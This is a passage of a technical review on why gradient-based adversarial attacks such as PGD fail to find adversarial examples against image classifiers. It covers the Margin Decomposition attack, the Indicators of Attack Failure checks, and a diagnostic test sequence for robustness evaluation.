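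On four CIFAR-10 networks with high ratios, twenty steps of PGD succeeded more often when the attack only raised the leading wrong logit than when it used the full margin loss. On a network with ordinary adversarial training, the full loss worked better. In one case on a high-ratio network, the attack could succeed by raising the true class's logit, which means the wrong class's logit rose even more.

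Ma and colleagues built the Margin Decomposition attack around this finding. It spends the first 20 of its 100 steps on one of the two terms, alternating between them from restart to restart, and the remaining 80 on the full margin loss. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack:

| Training method | PGD | PGD, 100 restarts of 400 steps | Separate targets | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
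| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 70.70% | 66.30% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 64.10% | 43.37% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 64.08% | 57.51% | 39.39% |
| Sensible | 60.61% | 56.00% | 48.40% | 39.91% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 45.32% | not tested | 44.67% | 44.70% |

The restart tests used only 1,000 images, which may be why the bilateral network did better under the longer attack. Restarts don't solve the problem. None of the four networks showed any of the five signs of hidden gradients.

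Margin Decomposition also starts with steps of 2ε, so separating the terms doesn't account for all of the improvement. Auto-PGD, which starts with equally large steps, had already reduced the adversarial interpolation network's accuracy to 52.87% with the DLR loss. The twenty-step comparison is clearer evidence of imbalance because only the loss changed.

Ma and colleagues suspected that label smoothing, which trains a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes, makes PGD overestimate robustness. When they added it to ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under the Margin Decomposition attack fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. The gain of nearly six points under PGD therefore did not reflect a real increase in robustness.

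### Short runs and discarded successes

Some attacks fail because they stop too soon. The published test of one defence, an ensemble of networks, used ten steps of 0.003 with ε = 0.031. From the clean image, no pixel could move further than 0.030, so the attack could not reach the edge of the ball. Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, defaults to ten steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. Those steps can move a pixel across the whole ball, but the loss may still be rising when the run ends.

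Other attacks find an adversarial example but don't return it. If the run continues to a point that the model classifies correctly, code that returns only the last point reports a failure. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found this flaw in the PGD code of four popular libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. It is unclear whether later versions have corrected it. Testers can avoid the problem in any version by checking the model's prediction at every step and keeping the best point themselves.

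### The Indicators of Attack Failure

Pintor and colleagues turned these causes into six automatic checks, each with a suggested fix:

| Indicator | Condition that triggers it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty component when computing the gradient |
| Unstable predictions | Random changes within a radius of 0.001 alter the loss by an average of 10% or more | Average the gradient over many random draws |
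| Silent success | The last point fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the run's total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack all parts of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

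Before running the full attack, the tester checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on a few images. After the attack, the tester checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of these explains the failures, the tester attacks a few images without the ε limit. Every class is then within range, so an adversarial example must exist.

The thresholds are deliberately cautious. The average change in the loss was at least 41% for the two defences with noisy gradients and at most about 3% for the other models, so any threshold between 10% and 30% would have separated them. The check for incomplete optimisation is cruder. It is triggered by any improvement in the last ten steps, which in a ten-step run means any improvement during the whole run.

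Pintor and colleagues repeated the published tests of seven defences on 100 images each, then corrected the attacks as the indicators suggested. The table shows the accuracy that each attack left:

| Defence | Published test | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Network that keeps only its strongest internal signals | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
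| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on nearby predictions | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression, attacked through a stand-in | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Classifier with an extra "reject" class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Silent successes made up 23% of the images in the published test of the network that keeps only its strongest signals, and 33% with random transformations. Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, which was enough to break the ensemble. It could not repair the gradients of the randomised defence, and it failed on distillation when it used cross-entropy. Two sound evaluations triggered none of the indicators.

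The unconstrained check also flagged six recent robust classifiers under Auto-PGD, and Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable. The check does not measure how large the error is inside the ball. For one of the six methods, which adds unlabelled training images, it flagged three or four images out of ten, depending on the loss. When Ma and colleagues tested a network trained this way, their strongest combination of attacks lowered its accuracy only from 61.99% under PGD to 59.53%. For max-margin training, the check flagged two images out of ten, but accuracy fell further, from 47.96% to 41.34%. Ten images are too few to rank networks by the size of the error.

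None of the six indicators detects the wrong direction in the three-class example. The gradient is stable and nonzero, the loss levels off, no earlier point fools the model, and the attack does not use a stand-in model. Without the ε limit, the attack continues to class B and succeeds. Pintor and colleagues caution that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator is triggered.

### Loss curves and the step of failure

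The path of a PGD run may not reveal whether the search failed. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* followed PGD for 20 steps on 3,000 correctly classified clothing images per model, using three copies of one small network with two convolutional layers. One copy had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. When the attack used ε = 0.2, the two adversarially trained copies had accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, but their average loss curves looked much alike, ending at 0.388 and 0.440.

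This similarity is less surprising because the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%. Gradient alignment, the similarity between successive gradients, differed between the two copies, which contradicts the abstract's description of it as alike. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for the copy trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2.

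The study concludes that the step at which the model first fails separates the copies best. But at ε = 0.1, about 85% and 89% of the images that the two hardened copies classify correctly survive the attack. Surviving images have no step of failure, so the timing of failure can differ only on the small remainder and doesn't help with the images that survive.

A smooth path does not prove that the search was thorough, because the loss also rises steadily and then levels off in the failed run of the three-class example.

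### A test sequence for one surviving image

Suppose that PGD has failed on one image. The tester first confirms that the gradient is stable and not zero, switches to a loss on the logits and keeps the best point of every run. Four tests follow:

1. Plot the highest loss so far at each step. If it never rises, the gradient or the step size is at fault. If it is still rising at the end, the run was too short.
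2. Add steps, and also try a run that starts with steps of 2ε. If the attack now succeeds, the original settings were too weak. Extra steps can't help a run that has begun to cycle.
3. Add restarts. If one succeeds, the original loss can lead to an adversarial example, but only from some starting points.
4. Target every wrong class t in turn by maximising z_t − z_y. Use the starting points that failed before, with the same number and size of steps.

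In the three-class example, more steps do not help, and over 3,072 pixel values a hundred restarts almost certainly fail too. But a run that targets C, starting from the clean image and taking steps of ε/4, fools the model at the fourth step.

If only the targeted test succeeds, this suggests that the failed runs followed a wrong direction, because the targeted run differs from them only in its objective. It uses the same network, starting points, step sizes and projection, so too few steps or a bug that discards successes would have harmed it too.

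Imbalanced gradients are the main exception. Targeting classes separately lowered the accuracy of the feature scattering network by 26 points, and Ma and colleagues believe that trying different targets partly avoids the imbalance. To tell imbalanced gradients from a wrong direction, the tester can find the wrong class with the smallest gap at the point where the failed run ended, then target that class in a new run. If the new run succeeds, PGD was already moving towards a reachable class and failed for another reason. A wrong direction is more likely if only a different class works, even after the tester has tried Margin Decomposition on the class that PGD approached.

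The tester can also measure the first direction itself. Let g be the loss gradient at the failed starting point, t the class that the targeted run reached, and d_t the gradient of z_t − z_y at the same point. The tester computes

Σ_i sign(g_i) · d_{t,i}

A negative sum means a small first step widens the gap to class t. In the two-pixel version of the example, both entries of g are positive and both entries of d_C are −1.5, so the sum is −3.

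To check whether only the initial direction was wrong, the tester can take one or two steps towards the target class t and then return to the original loss. If the run now succeeds, the original loss works well enough from a better start. A fully targeted run can't show this, because it keeps its target throughout. In the example, a single step of ε/4 towards C is enough for the cross-entropy run to succeed.

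An image that survives all four tests may still have an adversarial example in the ball, like the planted ones that a thousand restarts of PGD failed to find.

### Adding a gradient-free attack

An attack that uses only the model's outputs can expose faulty gradients. If it succeeds where every gradient attack failed, the gradients are probably misleading. RobustBench flags an evaluation when Square Attack, an attack of this kind, lowers accuracy more than the gradient attacks do.

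A failure is much less informative. SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points. In all nine comparisons by Schwinn and colleagues, it left accuracy higher than PGD did, even on a network with clearly faulty gradients. That network's accuracy was 42.1% under SPSA and 27.1% under PGD, but zero under their own attack, which averages gradients.

Using a gradient-free attack also does not correct a misleading loss. On the feature scattering network, SPSA succeeded on 28.2% of images with its usual loss and on 45.6% when Ma and colleagues replaced that loss with the losses from Margin Decomposition. In the three-class example, an attack that estimates the slope of the usual loss also moves towards B, so testing for a wrong direction with a gradient-free attack still requires a separate run for each target class.
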